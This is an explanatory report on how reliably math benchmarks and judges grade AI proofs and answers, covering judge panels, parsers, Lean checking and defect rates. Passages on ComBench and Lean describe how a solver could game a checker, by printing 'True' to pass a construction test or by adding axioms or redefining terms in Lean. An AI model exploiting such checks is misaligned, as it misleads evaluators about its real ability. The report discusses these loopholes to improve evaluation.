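The newest judges are very good at checking small claims. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026) tested whether models could prove that two computer programs do the same thing. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with a logic program on 99.98% and 99.97% of the individual claims in these proofs. Writing a whole proof was harder, and Opus succeeded on only 109 of 200 tasks.

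This supports splitting proofs, but each claim in that test was precise and came with exact rules for the programming language. Research mathematics can rarely be divided into claims that precise. Small error rates also add up over a long proof. GPT-6 Luna agreed on 98.23% of the claims, and at that rate a judge would get all of 50 independent claims right only about 41% of the time.

### Asking more than once

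Another remedy is to require several favourable verdicts. Grayzel tested this on 1,000 olympiad solutions with three cheap judges: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. When at least two had to accept, 74.4% of the accepted solutions were right, and the panel accepted 91.2% of the right ones. When all three had to accept, 85.5% of the accepted solutions were right, which still left about one in seven wrong, and the panel accepted 77.7% of the right ones.

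For their own benchmark, Kong and colleagues trained a judge on about 2,000 expert verdicts and 1,200 repaired proofs, and they accept a proof only if all eight of the judge's verdicts are favourable. On a separate set of proofs, this system reached an F1 of 82.1 and clearly beat GPT-5.5. The training and the unanimity rule both contribute to that result, so it doesn't show how much the rule helps on its own.

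To grade proofs from 0 to 7, Ospanov and colleagues have a model write an argument for each possible mark. The same model then rates how fair each argument is, and uses more of its 16 rounds on marks that have rated well or that it has rarely tried. On their olympiad solutions with planted errors, this improved weighted kappa by 26.4% over an earlier grading method and cut the grading error by 14%. The method may help most with partial credit, where a single verdict is often unstable.

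Requiring unanimity also helps when few proofs are correct, but most of the accepted proofs could still be wrong. Grayzel's figures imply that the panel accepted about 16% of the wrong solutions by majority and 7% when it had to be unanimous. If only 5% of the proofs were correct and these rates stayed the same, requiring unanimity would raise the share of accepted proofs that were correct from about 23% to 37%. It would also lead the panel to reject more than a fifth of the correct proofs.

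## Which checks work without an expert?

Judge models make far fewer mistakes when they don't have to follow an argument. An ordinary program can test some answers without a judge model, and Lean can check a whole proof. But each of these checks depends on something a person or a model has to get right beforehand, such as the reference answer, the checking program or the formal statement. If that is wrong, the verdict can be wrong even when the check runs as intended.

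### Comparing a final answer with a reference

Until August 2026, MathArena graded final answers with a parser, a program that turns a written answer into an expression it can calculate with. The parser used SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Such a program can compare 1/√2 with √2/2 by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. If the result is 0, the answers are equal.

Checking final answers with a parser works well for numbers and short formulas. It fails when the parser can't read the solver's notation or can't simplify the difference between the solver's answer and the reference answer. The instructions told models to put the final answer in a box, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did, so Dekoninck and colleagues added a follow-up request to reformat the answer. They also had a judge model grade the answers, and they reviewed every case in which it disagreed with the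 parser (fewer than 1% of answers). As the problems got harder, the parser needed more manual correction, and they replaced it with a judge model.

The new judge was 99.65% accurate on past editions of ArXivMath, which means it misjudged about one response in 286. Its true accuracy could be slightly lower, because the labels presumably came from the earlier system, and an error that the parser and the earlier judge both made would count as a correct label. Still, grading errors this rare are unlikely to matter much compared with the other faults a benchmark can have.

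Older judges were much worse at the same task. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up the problem statements in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, and had five solvers attempt the 4,181 problems suitable for exact-answer grading. Omni-Judge, which came with the original benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then compared the solvers' answers with the reference answers.

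The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. Excluding cases where the problem or its reference answer was faulty, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. This rate applies only to disagreements, but it implies that Omni-Judge misgraded roughly 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong.

Most of Omni-Judge's errors were failures to recognise whether two answers were equal. In one case, the only difference was that one fraction was simplified further than the other. In a harder case, the reference answer was a sum:

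min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + min(n − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2n − 1)

GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. This equals the reference answer for every n (both give 7 when n is 4), but Omni-Judge rejected it because the reference involves no rounding. A parser could easily fail here too, since showing that the expressions are equal takes a short argument.

GPT-5's score was almost the same whether Omni-Judge or GPT-5 mini graded it, because the judges' disagreements largely cancelled out. Other solvers' scores changed enough to move Gemini 3 Pro into first place when GPT-5 mini graded. The two judges' scores for a solver differed by at most 3.3 percentage points on the easiest problems, but on the hardest, Omni-Judge scored one solver 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another 3.9 points higher. Omni-Judge, the weaker judge, therefore distorted the results most on the problems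 that are supposed to separate the best solvers.

A better judge does not help if the reference answer is wrong. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 gave a general condition that also covers other pairs, such as (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini, the more accurate judge, wrongly rejected this answer because it had instructions to treat the reference answer as correct. Omni-Judge accepted it.

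The mathematicians found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers among the 100 disagreements, along with three problems that were not well-posed. These faults are probably less common in the benchmark as a whole, since a faulty reference answer is likely to cause a disagreement. A mathematician had already reviewed every problem statement twice but missed the three ambiguities, which became clear only when someone tried to solve the problems.

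Comparing answers also can't show that a question is unanswerable. One of the problems that Ballon and colleagues set aside asks for the perimeter of a figure, but the figure is missing. GPT-5's response was a request for the missing figure. Omni-Judge marked this response wrong because it lacked the reference answer, 23.

### Asking for proofs of false statements

Dekoninck and colleagues used a panel of three judge models to grade proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but still reviewed every solution by hand. BrokenArXiv avoids most of this manual review because its task is to prove statements that recent papers have refuted.

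One statement from the August edition concerns groups, which are sets with an operation for combining two elements. It claims that some finite group with an odd number of elements, not all of which commute, has a probability of exactly 1/17 that two random elements commute. No such group exists, so any supposed proof contains a mistake. The judge doesn't have to find the mistake. It only has to decide what the response claims, and it awards points accordingly:

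- **0 points:** the response claims to prove the false statement.
- **1 point:** it proves an altered statement without admitting the change.
- **2 points:** it admits that it changed the statement, that its proof is incomplete, or that it could not find a proof.
- **3 points:** it says that the statement is false.

Dekoninck and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with a human annotator's on 100 random responses. The two agreed on 95, and further review found that the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements. If both were right wherever they agreed, the judge made two errors and the human made three. That difference is too small to show that the judge is better, but the human's errors show that a human label can be wrong even when the task is mostly careful reading.

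Three stronger models also regraded the September responses. Each gave the same verdict as the original judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at least 96.9% of the time, and most solvers' scores moved by no more than 2.3 points. The exception was Muse Spark Open, some of whose answers were ambiguous or incomplete. Its score rose from 27.0% to 34.6% when GPT-6.1 Sol did the grading, which would move it from tenth to eighth place among the 11 solvers. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also a solver, but its grades showed no sign of bias towards its own responses. It gave them 26.7%, while the other judges gave them between 26.1% and 27.4%.

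The judge still needs some mathematics to notice when a solver has changed the statement. One false statement covered every dimension from 2 upwards, although it is true in dimension 2 and false in dimension 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it would focus on dimension 2 because the result extends trivially to the others. A judge that accepted this remark would miss the error. If an altered statement still directly contradicts the paper's result, the judge can award at most one point.

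The main limitation of BrokenArXiv is that it measures whether solvers make false claims, not whether they can prove true ones. A solver that always said it could not find a proof would score 66.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol was not simply avoiding claims of proof, because it claimed a full proof in 66% of attempts on the corresponding true statements, compared with 2% on the false ones. But this comparison does not show how many of the 70 proofs it claimed were correct. Someone would have to check them, and BrokenArXiv was designed to avoid that work.

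### Programs that test a construction

Some problems ask for an object, such as a colouring, a network or a set of numbers, that a program can test in place of a judge model. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for 50 of its 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics. The solver writes a proof, which a judge model grades, and submits a construction, which a Python program tests.

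In one example, from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad, a mountain has n² stations at different heights, and two companies each run k cable cars. Each car goes from one station to a higher one. Within a company, no two cars share a starting point or a finishing point, and a car that starts higher also finishes higher. A company links two stations if a passenger can ride up from one to the other using one or more of its cars. The task is to find the smallest k that guarantees that both companies link the same pair of stations. The answer is n² − n + 1.

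Part of the proof shows that n² − n cars per company are not enough to guarantee that some pair of stations is linked by both companies. With n = 3, there are nine stations and six cars per company. If the stations are numbered from the bottom up, the first company can run cars from 1 to 2 to 3, from 4 to 5 to 6, and from 7 to 8 to 9. The second can run them from 1 to 4 to 7, from 2 to 5 to 8, and from 3 to 6 to 9. No pair of stations is then linked by both companies.

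ComBench requires the same kind of construction with n = 33, so there are 1,089 stations and 1,056 cars per company. The program checks the number of cars and the rules about where they start and finish. It then works out which pairs of stations each company links and rejects the construction if both companies link the same pair.

It would be easy to write a program that tests the wrong property, such as one that only checks that the companies have no individual car in common. With nine stations, one company could run cars from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on up to 7, while the other ran them from 1 to 3, 2 to 4, and so on up to 8. Each would have six cars, all within the rules. The program would accept this construction because no car appears twice, even though both companies link station 1 to station 3.

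Zhang and colleagues use a model-assisted audit and a final human inspection to look for such faults. The reviewers check whether the construction task keeps the original problem's meaning and difficulty. They also check whether the program would reject plausible but invalid objects and accept any valid object, not only the one its writer had in mind.

Every program must also accept a reference construction. This test is useful but can't detect a program that is too lenient, since a program that accepted everything would pass. The faulty cable-car program would also pass, because the companies in the reference construction share no cars.

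The published cable-car program seems to have another weakness. It runs each submission as Python code and accepts it if the program prints "True", so a solver could apparently pass by submitting an expression that prints "True" and then quits, without constructing anything.

Even a program that makes no errors can check only part of a solution. A valid construction for n = 33 shows that 1,056 cars are not enough in that case, but it does not show whether 1,057 are enough or what the answer is for other values of n. ComBench therefore also grades the proof, and lowers a high proof score if the construction fails. GPT-5.5's average proof score on these problems fell from 72.3% to 68.4% once failed constructions were counted. Some of those failures may be unfair, because the program rejects a sound construction if the solver describes it in the wrong format.

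FrontierMath: Open Problems uses programs to check solutions to 50 problems that were unsolved when its builders chose them. Epoch AI chose this approach because it could not rely on models to evaluate advanced mathematics in ordinary language, according to its *FrontierMath* overview page. But Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs for those problems could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. When a program does accept a solution, a mathematician has to confirm it before it counts in the benchmark's main chart, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

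Some of these programs check for strong numerical evidence instead of proof. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of HorizonMath, another set of open problems, which accepts a formula if its value matches a known number to high precision. Such matches can mislead. For example, e^(π√163) differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth, but it isn't one. A formula that simply contains the known digits can also pass the numerical check, so HorizonMath uses a judge model to reject such formulas.

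Programs of this kind can confirm that an object works, but if a problem has no solution, the solver has nothing to submit. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of its open problems are unsolvable in the required form, so failing one of them does not show that the solver lacks ability.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean can handle general statements as well as individual objects. Someone first translates the problem into a formal statement in Lean's language. The solver then writes a proof, and Lean's trusted checking program, called the kernel, accepts or rejects it. The result does not depend on how persuasive or conventional the proof looks, so the faults that mislead judge models do not affect it.

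A solver might still try to cheat. Lean lets users add their own axioms, which are assumptions that need no proof, so a submission could simply assume the result. It could also leave a step unproved, or redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial. Benchmarks guard against this with Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. It compiles the submission in isolation and accepts it only if it meets three conditions:

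1. The submission proves exactly the same statement as the benchmark's trusted copy, with the same definitions.
2. It uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.
3. The whole proof passes the kernel again from the beginning.

The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel, in Comparator or in the software that isolates the submission. Epoch AI says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false acceptances to be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise.

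A failed attempt is much harder to interpret. A solver may have found a correct argument but been unable to express it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on results missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. One AI-generated proof about distances between points was 18 pages in ordinary language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the original could cite.

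Lean scores partly measure programming skill. On the September edition of ArXivLean, MathArena's benchmark of formal proofs, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47.2% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35.8%. On ArXivMath for the same month, Sol scored higher, with 91.5% to Opus's 82.1%. The reversal could be chance, since ArXivLean has only 53 problems, but Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus's stronger coding may explain it.

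### Does the formal statement match the problem?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches the original problem. Small differences between the two can change the meaning completely.

A literal translation into Lean can make a true statement false. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. In ordinary arithmetic, a − b + b = a for all natural numbers, but a model's literal translation of this is false because 3 − 5 + 5 comes to 5 instead of 3. A translation can also make a false statement true. If it accidentally requires contradictory conditions, such as a number being both prime and divisible by 4, the formal statement is true whatever its conclusion.

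The effect of a mistake in a formal statement depends on what the benchmark asks for. If solvers have to prove the statement and the mistake makes it false, no one can earn the point. If they may prove either the statement or its negation, the same mistake can give an easy point to anyone who notices it. A mistake that makes the statement true by accident gives an easy point in both cases.

For ArXivLean, models extract results from recent papers and translate them into Lean. One of MathArena's builders, who is experienced in Lean, then compares each formal statement with the original claim. The reviewer also keeps only statements whose proofs can reasonably be written in Lean, because models score near zero without this selection. The benchmark is therefore narrower than research mathematics, and combinatorics accounts for about half of the current problems.

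*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used no such review. The benchmark contains 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. An agent based on Google's Gemini had translated them into Lean for an earlier project. A solver can prove either a conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair problem. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%) with a budget of $50 per conjecture.

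There are some reasons to trust these translations. Conjectures about integer sequences mostly involve simple operations on whole numbers, which leave less room for error than elaborate definitions. In the earlier project, a person reviewed the 44 conjectures its system had resolved and found no mistranslations. With only 44 cases, though, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, and most of the conjectures Opus resolved were not among them.

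Adamczewski checked the original results with one proof checker and later ran a second, Comparator, on Opus's submissions. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that the first checker had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. These changes lowered the total from 147 to 144. Neither checker compares the formal statements with the encyclopedia, so both would miss an ordinary mistranslation.

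Adamczewski thinks it likely that at least some of the conjectures are mistranslated, and that these are easier to resolve than the correct ones. Adamczewski still expects the benchmark to be useful for comparing solvers, because such errors are unlikely to favour one model strongly over another. That is reasonable for rankings, but the 30% is less reliable as an estimate of the share of open conjectures a model can settle, because easy mistranslations would inflate it.

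FrontierMath Erdős was prepared with more care. Contributors to a public library had already translated 50 of its 68 conjectures. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom, the mathematician who chose the problems, then reviewed each of these to confirm that it matched the original. In September 2026, Epoch AI called this an initial review, warned that its team were not Lean experts, and said it was seeking further expert review. Errors would matter more here than in OEIS Open because GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% represents two solved problems, so one mistranslation among them would halve it.

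Even an expert may have to choose between several meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a problem in which the mathematician Paul Erdős used the word "density" without specifying which of several definitions applied. In the earlier Google project, an AI agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another. Under a third, the question is still open, although Bloom's website now lists the problem as solved. Even if all the Lean proofs are correct, they don't show which definition Erdős meant.

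On Lean's own public leaderboard, people carefully review proposed problems before they enter the benchmark, and a program called Comparator then checks every solution automatically. This is a sensible division of work, since people review each problem only once, however many solvers attempt it.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI has used Lean on a much larger scale for research results. In August 2026 it released ten results in mathematics and computer science, each with a Lean proof written by its model, according to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On October 6 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

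This time, only 42% of the results (about 156) came with a complete Lean proof (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that it had also repaired 14 other proofs by October 10, and note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. These 17 cases are a minimum, because readers had only had four days to examine hundreds of papers.

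Leech and colleagues also reported that nobody had yet checked whether the formal statements matched the original problems. This check should be quick for some results. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. Someone who knows Lean and the subject can compare those lines with the claim without reading the whole paper.

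Without a Lean proof, a reader may have to check more than one paper. Another manuscript in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The written proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release. No one had confirmed either result by October 10, and an error in either could undermine the proof. A complete Lean proof would have to include proofs of both.

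## Why do defects collect among the hardest problems, and what do they do to scores?

Even a few defective problems that slip through a benchmark's checks can account for much of what strong solvers appear to get wrong. A strong solver gets most of the sound problems right, so its apparent failures are a mix of hard problems and defective ones, and the defective share grows as solvers improve.

### The selection effect

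Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 problems (5%) have a wrong reference answer, and that a strong solver gets 90% of the other 950 right and fails 95. It also appears to fail the 50 defective problems, because the grader rejects the right answer and the solver is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the reference. So 50 of the 145 problems it appears to fail, or 34%, are defective.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If a share e of the problems have wrong reference answers, and the solver gets a share a of the sound ones right, the defective share of its apparent failures is

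e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

With 5% of the reference answers wrong, the share rises steeply as solvers improve:

| Sound problems solved | Sound problems failed | Defective problems "failed" | Defective share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 50 | 91% |

The number of defective problems is the same in every row, so defects that hardly matter when a benchmark is new can account for most of the remaining failures a year or two later. Even if only 1% of the reference answers are wrong, they cause about a third of the recorded failures of a solver that is right 98% of the time.

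Older benchmarks written by people show the effect. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from 15 benchmarks that models had nearly mastered, inspecting every problem on which at least one of several models was marked wrong. Faults in the benchmark caused 77% of the average model's errors on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and 48% on GSM8K. The figure was 5% on a set of 270 high-school mathematics questions, only two of which were faulty.

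### Filtering and paying for difficulty

If a builder keeps only the problems that a model fails, the last column of that table gives the defect rate of the new benchmark. Filtering with several models can raise that rate. Suppose three models each solve 90% of the sound problems, and all three fail the same 4%. The filter then keeps 38 of the 950 sound problems and all 50 defective ones, so 57% of the new benchmark is defective.

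*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter like this. The exam contains 2,500 expert-written questions across many subjects, and contributors could submit only questions that leading models had failed. Of about 70,000 questions attempted, the models failed some 13,000, which then went to human review. If 5% of the attempted questions had wrong reference answers, and no model matched any of those answers, 3,500 of the 13,000 sent to reviewers (27%) would have been defective. The true figure is unknown, and models can match a wrong answer by luck on a multiple-choice question.

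The exam also had a $500,000 prize pool. A contributor earned nothing for a sound question that the models could solve, while a question with a mistake in it passed the filter. This can fill a benchmark with errors even if nobody cheats, because a contributor who keeps revising a question until the models fail may stop at the first revision that contains a mistake. Model-written benchmarks create the same incentive when they reward difficulty, as the author rating in MathDuels does, or when a problem is rewritten until a solver fails it.

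In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole exam with experts and models. They confirmed 668 questions as released, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. GPT-5.2 had scored 14% on the text-only questions whose wording or reference answer they changed, compared with 33% on the full exam. After the corrections, it scored 52% on those questions and 43% on the full exam. For all seven models with published scores, the flawed questions had looked like the hardest ones but were easier than average once corrected.

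Part of that reversal may come from how Zhai and colleagues found the defects. They compared the reference answers with those of several models, so they were more likely to notice a wrong reference answer if models could solve the question. The full exam also includes the unsettled questions, and any defects in those lower its scores.

### The physics re-grading

The clearest measurement of the selection effect comes from physics. In September 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reported an expert audit of six benchmarks. For four of them, the researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and sent reviewers only the questions where the grader had rejected every attempt. The model had up to five attempts at each question on PHYBench and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and one attempt on the other two.

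| Benchmark | Questions tested | Questions audited | Defective problem | Grading error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

The first three benchmarks draw on public exercises and examinations. The reviewers blamed the benchmark or the grader in 148 of those 152 cases (97%). Rule-based programs on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics made most of the grading errors, often by failing to recognise equivalent answers.

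In Humanity's Last Exam, almost all the faults were in the questions or reference answers. One question about the angles between stars asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so their ratio can't be negative, but the reference answer is −√2. The correct answer is 2 − √2.

These percentages apply to questions that a strong solver appeared to fail, and are much higher than the rates for all questions. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, 88% of the audited questions were defective, but these defective questions made up 43% of the full set. On UGPhysics, 82% of the audited questions were defective, making up 18% of the full set. The full-set figures are minimums, because nobody audited the questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol's answer had matched the reference.

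The researchers then removed the defective questions and regraded the rest with a judge model. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% on PHYBench, from 13.0% to 94.6% on PRISM-Physics, from 83.0% to 92.1% on UGPhysics, and from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

Removing questions that a model failed raises its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol originally earned the equivalent of about 95 correct answers on 202 questions. Dividing 95 by the 116 questions that remained gives 82%, slightly more than the corrected score. The removals therefore account for the whole increase, and how much the increase means depends on whether the reviewers were right to call those questions defective.

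The fifth benchmark, CMT-Benchmark, is better evidence because it avoided the selection effect. Experts checked all 50 of its questions, which cover the theory of solids and similar materials, regardless of the model's answers. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on almost the same set of questions, and the same judge model graded both runs.

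On the sixth, CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol had an official score of 32.3% on 70 problems. The experts could not see the official solutions, so they derived their own for 56 problems. The model scored 82.6% against these solutions, before anyone had repaired a problem statement. Even if it had failed the other 14 problems, it would have scored 66% overall. Different testing conditions may explain some of the gap from the official score, but the researchers attribute most of it to how the answers were evaluated.

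Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 audited questions on the first four benchmarks, and they chose different labels for 56. In 34 of those cases, they disagreed only on whether the problem or the grader was at fault. Even if the solver was at fault in all of the other 22, solver errors would make up at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%. That calculation assumes the reviewers were right where they agreed, but they had all seen a preliminary review written by AI, which may have swayed them in the same direction.

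Mathematics probably has fewer defects of this kind than physics, because physics questions often depend on unstated conventions. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not confirm in their released form, more than 92% of the mathematics questions had valid wording, compared with 30% of the physics questions. Most of the other physics questions were uncertain rather than clearly wrong. However, 37% of the mathematics questions had invalid reference answers.

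### Ceilings and undeserved points

If a share e of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores 1 − e. With 5% wrong, it scores 95%, and only a solver that repeats some of the author's mistakes can score higher. In general, a solver that gets a share a of the sound problems right, and matches a share m of the wrong reference answers, scores

(1 − e)a + em.

When scores are close to the maximum, a solver may score higher because it makes more of the same mistakes as the benchmark's author, not because it is better at mathematics.

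The ceiling is less strict when a problem is badly worded, because a solver can guess what the author meant. In one GSM8K problem, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and 40 new cows are divided equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are then in eight of the stalls. The answer is 192 with ten stalls and 176 with twenty, and a solver gets the point if it picks the author's reading.

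Models often seem to give the expected answer to a faulty problem. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 27 of 300 GSM8K problems (9%), all but one of them badly worded. The average model lost points on only about 10 of the 300, so it must have been marked correct on at least 17 of the faulty ones. The models may have guessed well, or they may have memorised the answers, since GSM8K is public.

### When rankings survive

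If every solver matches the same share of the wrong reference answers, those errors shrink the gaps between solvers slightly but don't change their order. Something close to this happened on the full Humanity's Last Exam, where all seven models kept their order after the corrections, although Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

Wrong reference answers can change the ranking of solvers when one solver matches more of them than another. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong. Solver A gets 96% of the problems with correct reference answers right and never matches a wrong one, so it scores 91.2%. Solver B gets only 94% of those problems right but matches 60% of the wrong answers, so it scores 92.3% and ranks above A, even though A is better at mathematics.

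In a model-written benchmark, B could be from the same family as the model that wrote or validated the answers. Shared training data can have the same effect. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) attributes the ranking changes in an earlier study of image and text benchmarks to larger models learning systematic labelling errors in training and repeating them on the test.

A model that had learned a benchmark's wrong answers should lose points when those answers are corrected. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) corrected answers in a test of choosing which meaning a word has in a sentence. On the 211 items with corrected labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5, so it had not simply memorised the old labels.

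Defective problems are most likely to change a ranking when scores are close. If two solvers get 97% and 96% of 950 sound problems right, they are fewer than ten problems apart, so the 50 defective problems can easily decide which one leads. When *TPS-CalcBench* (2026) cut its set of engineering calculations from 810 questions to 420 cleaner ones, GPT-5.2 stayed first but GPT-5.1 and GLM-5 swapped places.

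Grading errors can do more damage than this. On PHYBench, the original program put Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 46.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol with 26.5%. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol had 90.2%, Gemini 89.9% and Fable 87.6%. With only 87 questions left, those differences are too small to rank the three models, so the 20-point gap between first and last was probably a product of the faulty evaluation. (The audit chose its questions by GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, which may have helped that model a little.)

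### What a correlation of 0.95 can show

MathArena's ArXivMath benchmark might have biases of this kind, because a model writes its questions and AI may have helped with some of the source papers. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that any such biases do not significantly affect the results, citing a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship) across 28 models between scores on ArXivMath and on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose questions experts wrote.

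The correlation is good evidence that the two benchmarks measure much the same general ability. It would be far lower if ArXivMath's reference answers were mostly wrong or its questions rewarded an unrelated skill. The number of models also strengthens the evidence. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models, because correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models the researchers choose.

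But we can learn very little from the correlation about how many problems are defective. If wrong reference answers lower every model's score by the same fraction, the correlation doesn't change, whether that fraction is 5% or 30%.

It is also a weak test for bias, because the models differ so much in strength. In August 2026, ArXivMath scores ranged from 43.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 to 96.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol among just the five models that Dekoninck and colleagues chose as representative. Let S be the standard deviation of the models' true scores, a measure of how widely they are spread, and let d be the standard deviation of the distortions that a benchmark adds. If the distortions are unrelated to ability and the other benchmark is perfect, the correlation is

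S / √(S² + d²).

When models' scores have a spread of 25 points, distortions of 8 points still give a correlation of 0.95. Among models of similar strength, with a spread of 5 points, the same distortions would reduce it to 0.53. A bias towards one model family could be almost impossible to see in the correlation. If ArXivMath gave a quarter of the models 5 undeserved points each, an otherwise perfect correlation would fall only to 0.996.

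Studies of other benchmarks show that two rankings can be highly correlated even when models near the top change places. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests predictions about changes to companies. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but one model fell from second to fifth. *AI Cartography* (2026) recalculated a large leaderboard to reduce noise. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the old one, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

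*Benchmark^2* (2026) found high correlations between most of the mathematics benchmarks it compared, so a correlation of 0.95 does little to distinguish ArXivMath. The standard of comparison is also imperfect, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that 12 of the experts' problems were corrected and seven removed in June.

The experiment with question sets from three models is a more direct test of family bias. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better on its own set, but the ranking was the same on all three. Small differences between the leaders are still unreliable. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Gemini 4 Argon by 3.5 points, or about two questions, on the August edition of ArXivMath, then lost to it by 5.6 points in September and 3.2 in October.

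A human reviewer had also approved the ArXivMath questions used to calculate the 0.95 correlation, so it can't show what would happen without that review.

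## Do human experts catch the errors?

Experts who check a benchmark catch some of its errors but can miss many. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI later corrected or removed 42% of them after an AI-assisted review reported errors that the vetting had missed. Experts have done better at deciding whether a suspected error is real, although this is slow and they do not always succeed.

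### The FrontierMath corrections

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in November 2024, according to Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. The benchmark grew to 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Solvers answer each problem with a short Python program that returns a single object, often a whole number or an algebraic expression.

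On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, and promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. The corrected version came out on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives these totals:

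| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, but only 5 of the 128 in the easier tiers. Research-level problems may be harder to repair.

In May, Epoch AI announced that a review still in progress had flagged fatal errors in a third of the problems. The final figure of 42%, from June, counts every problem that Epoch AI corrected or removed, whatever the fault. Even if all the problems flagged in May had fatal errors, about 30 of the problems changed by June had not been flagged then. Those may have had lesser faults, or they may have been reviewed after the May announcement. The changelog does not separate wrong reference answers from badly worded questions.

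People had expected far fewer errors. Value the Markets puts the original estimate at 7% to 10%, while Digital Applied (2026) reports that early human reviews found that about 5% of problems needed correction. Both sources are second-hand, but even 10% is less than a quarter of the final figure. If the 5% figure is right and those reviewers checked a typical sample, they caught only about one in eight faulty problems.

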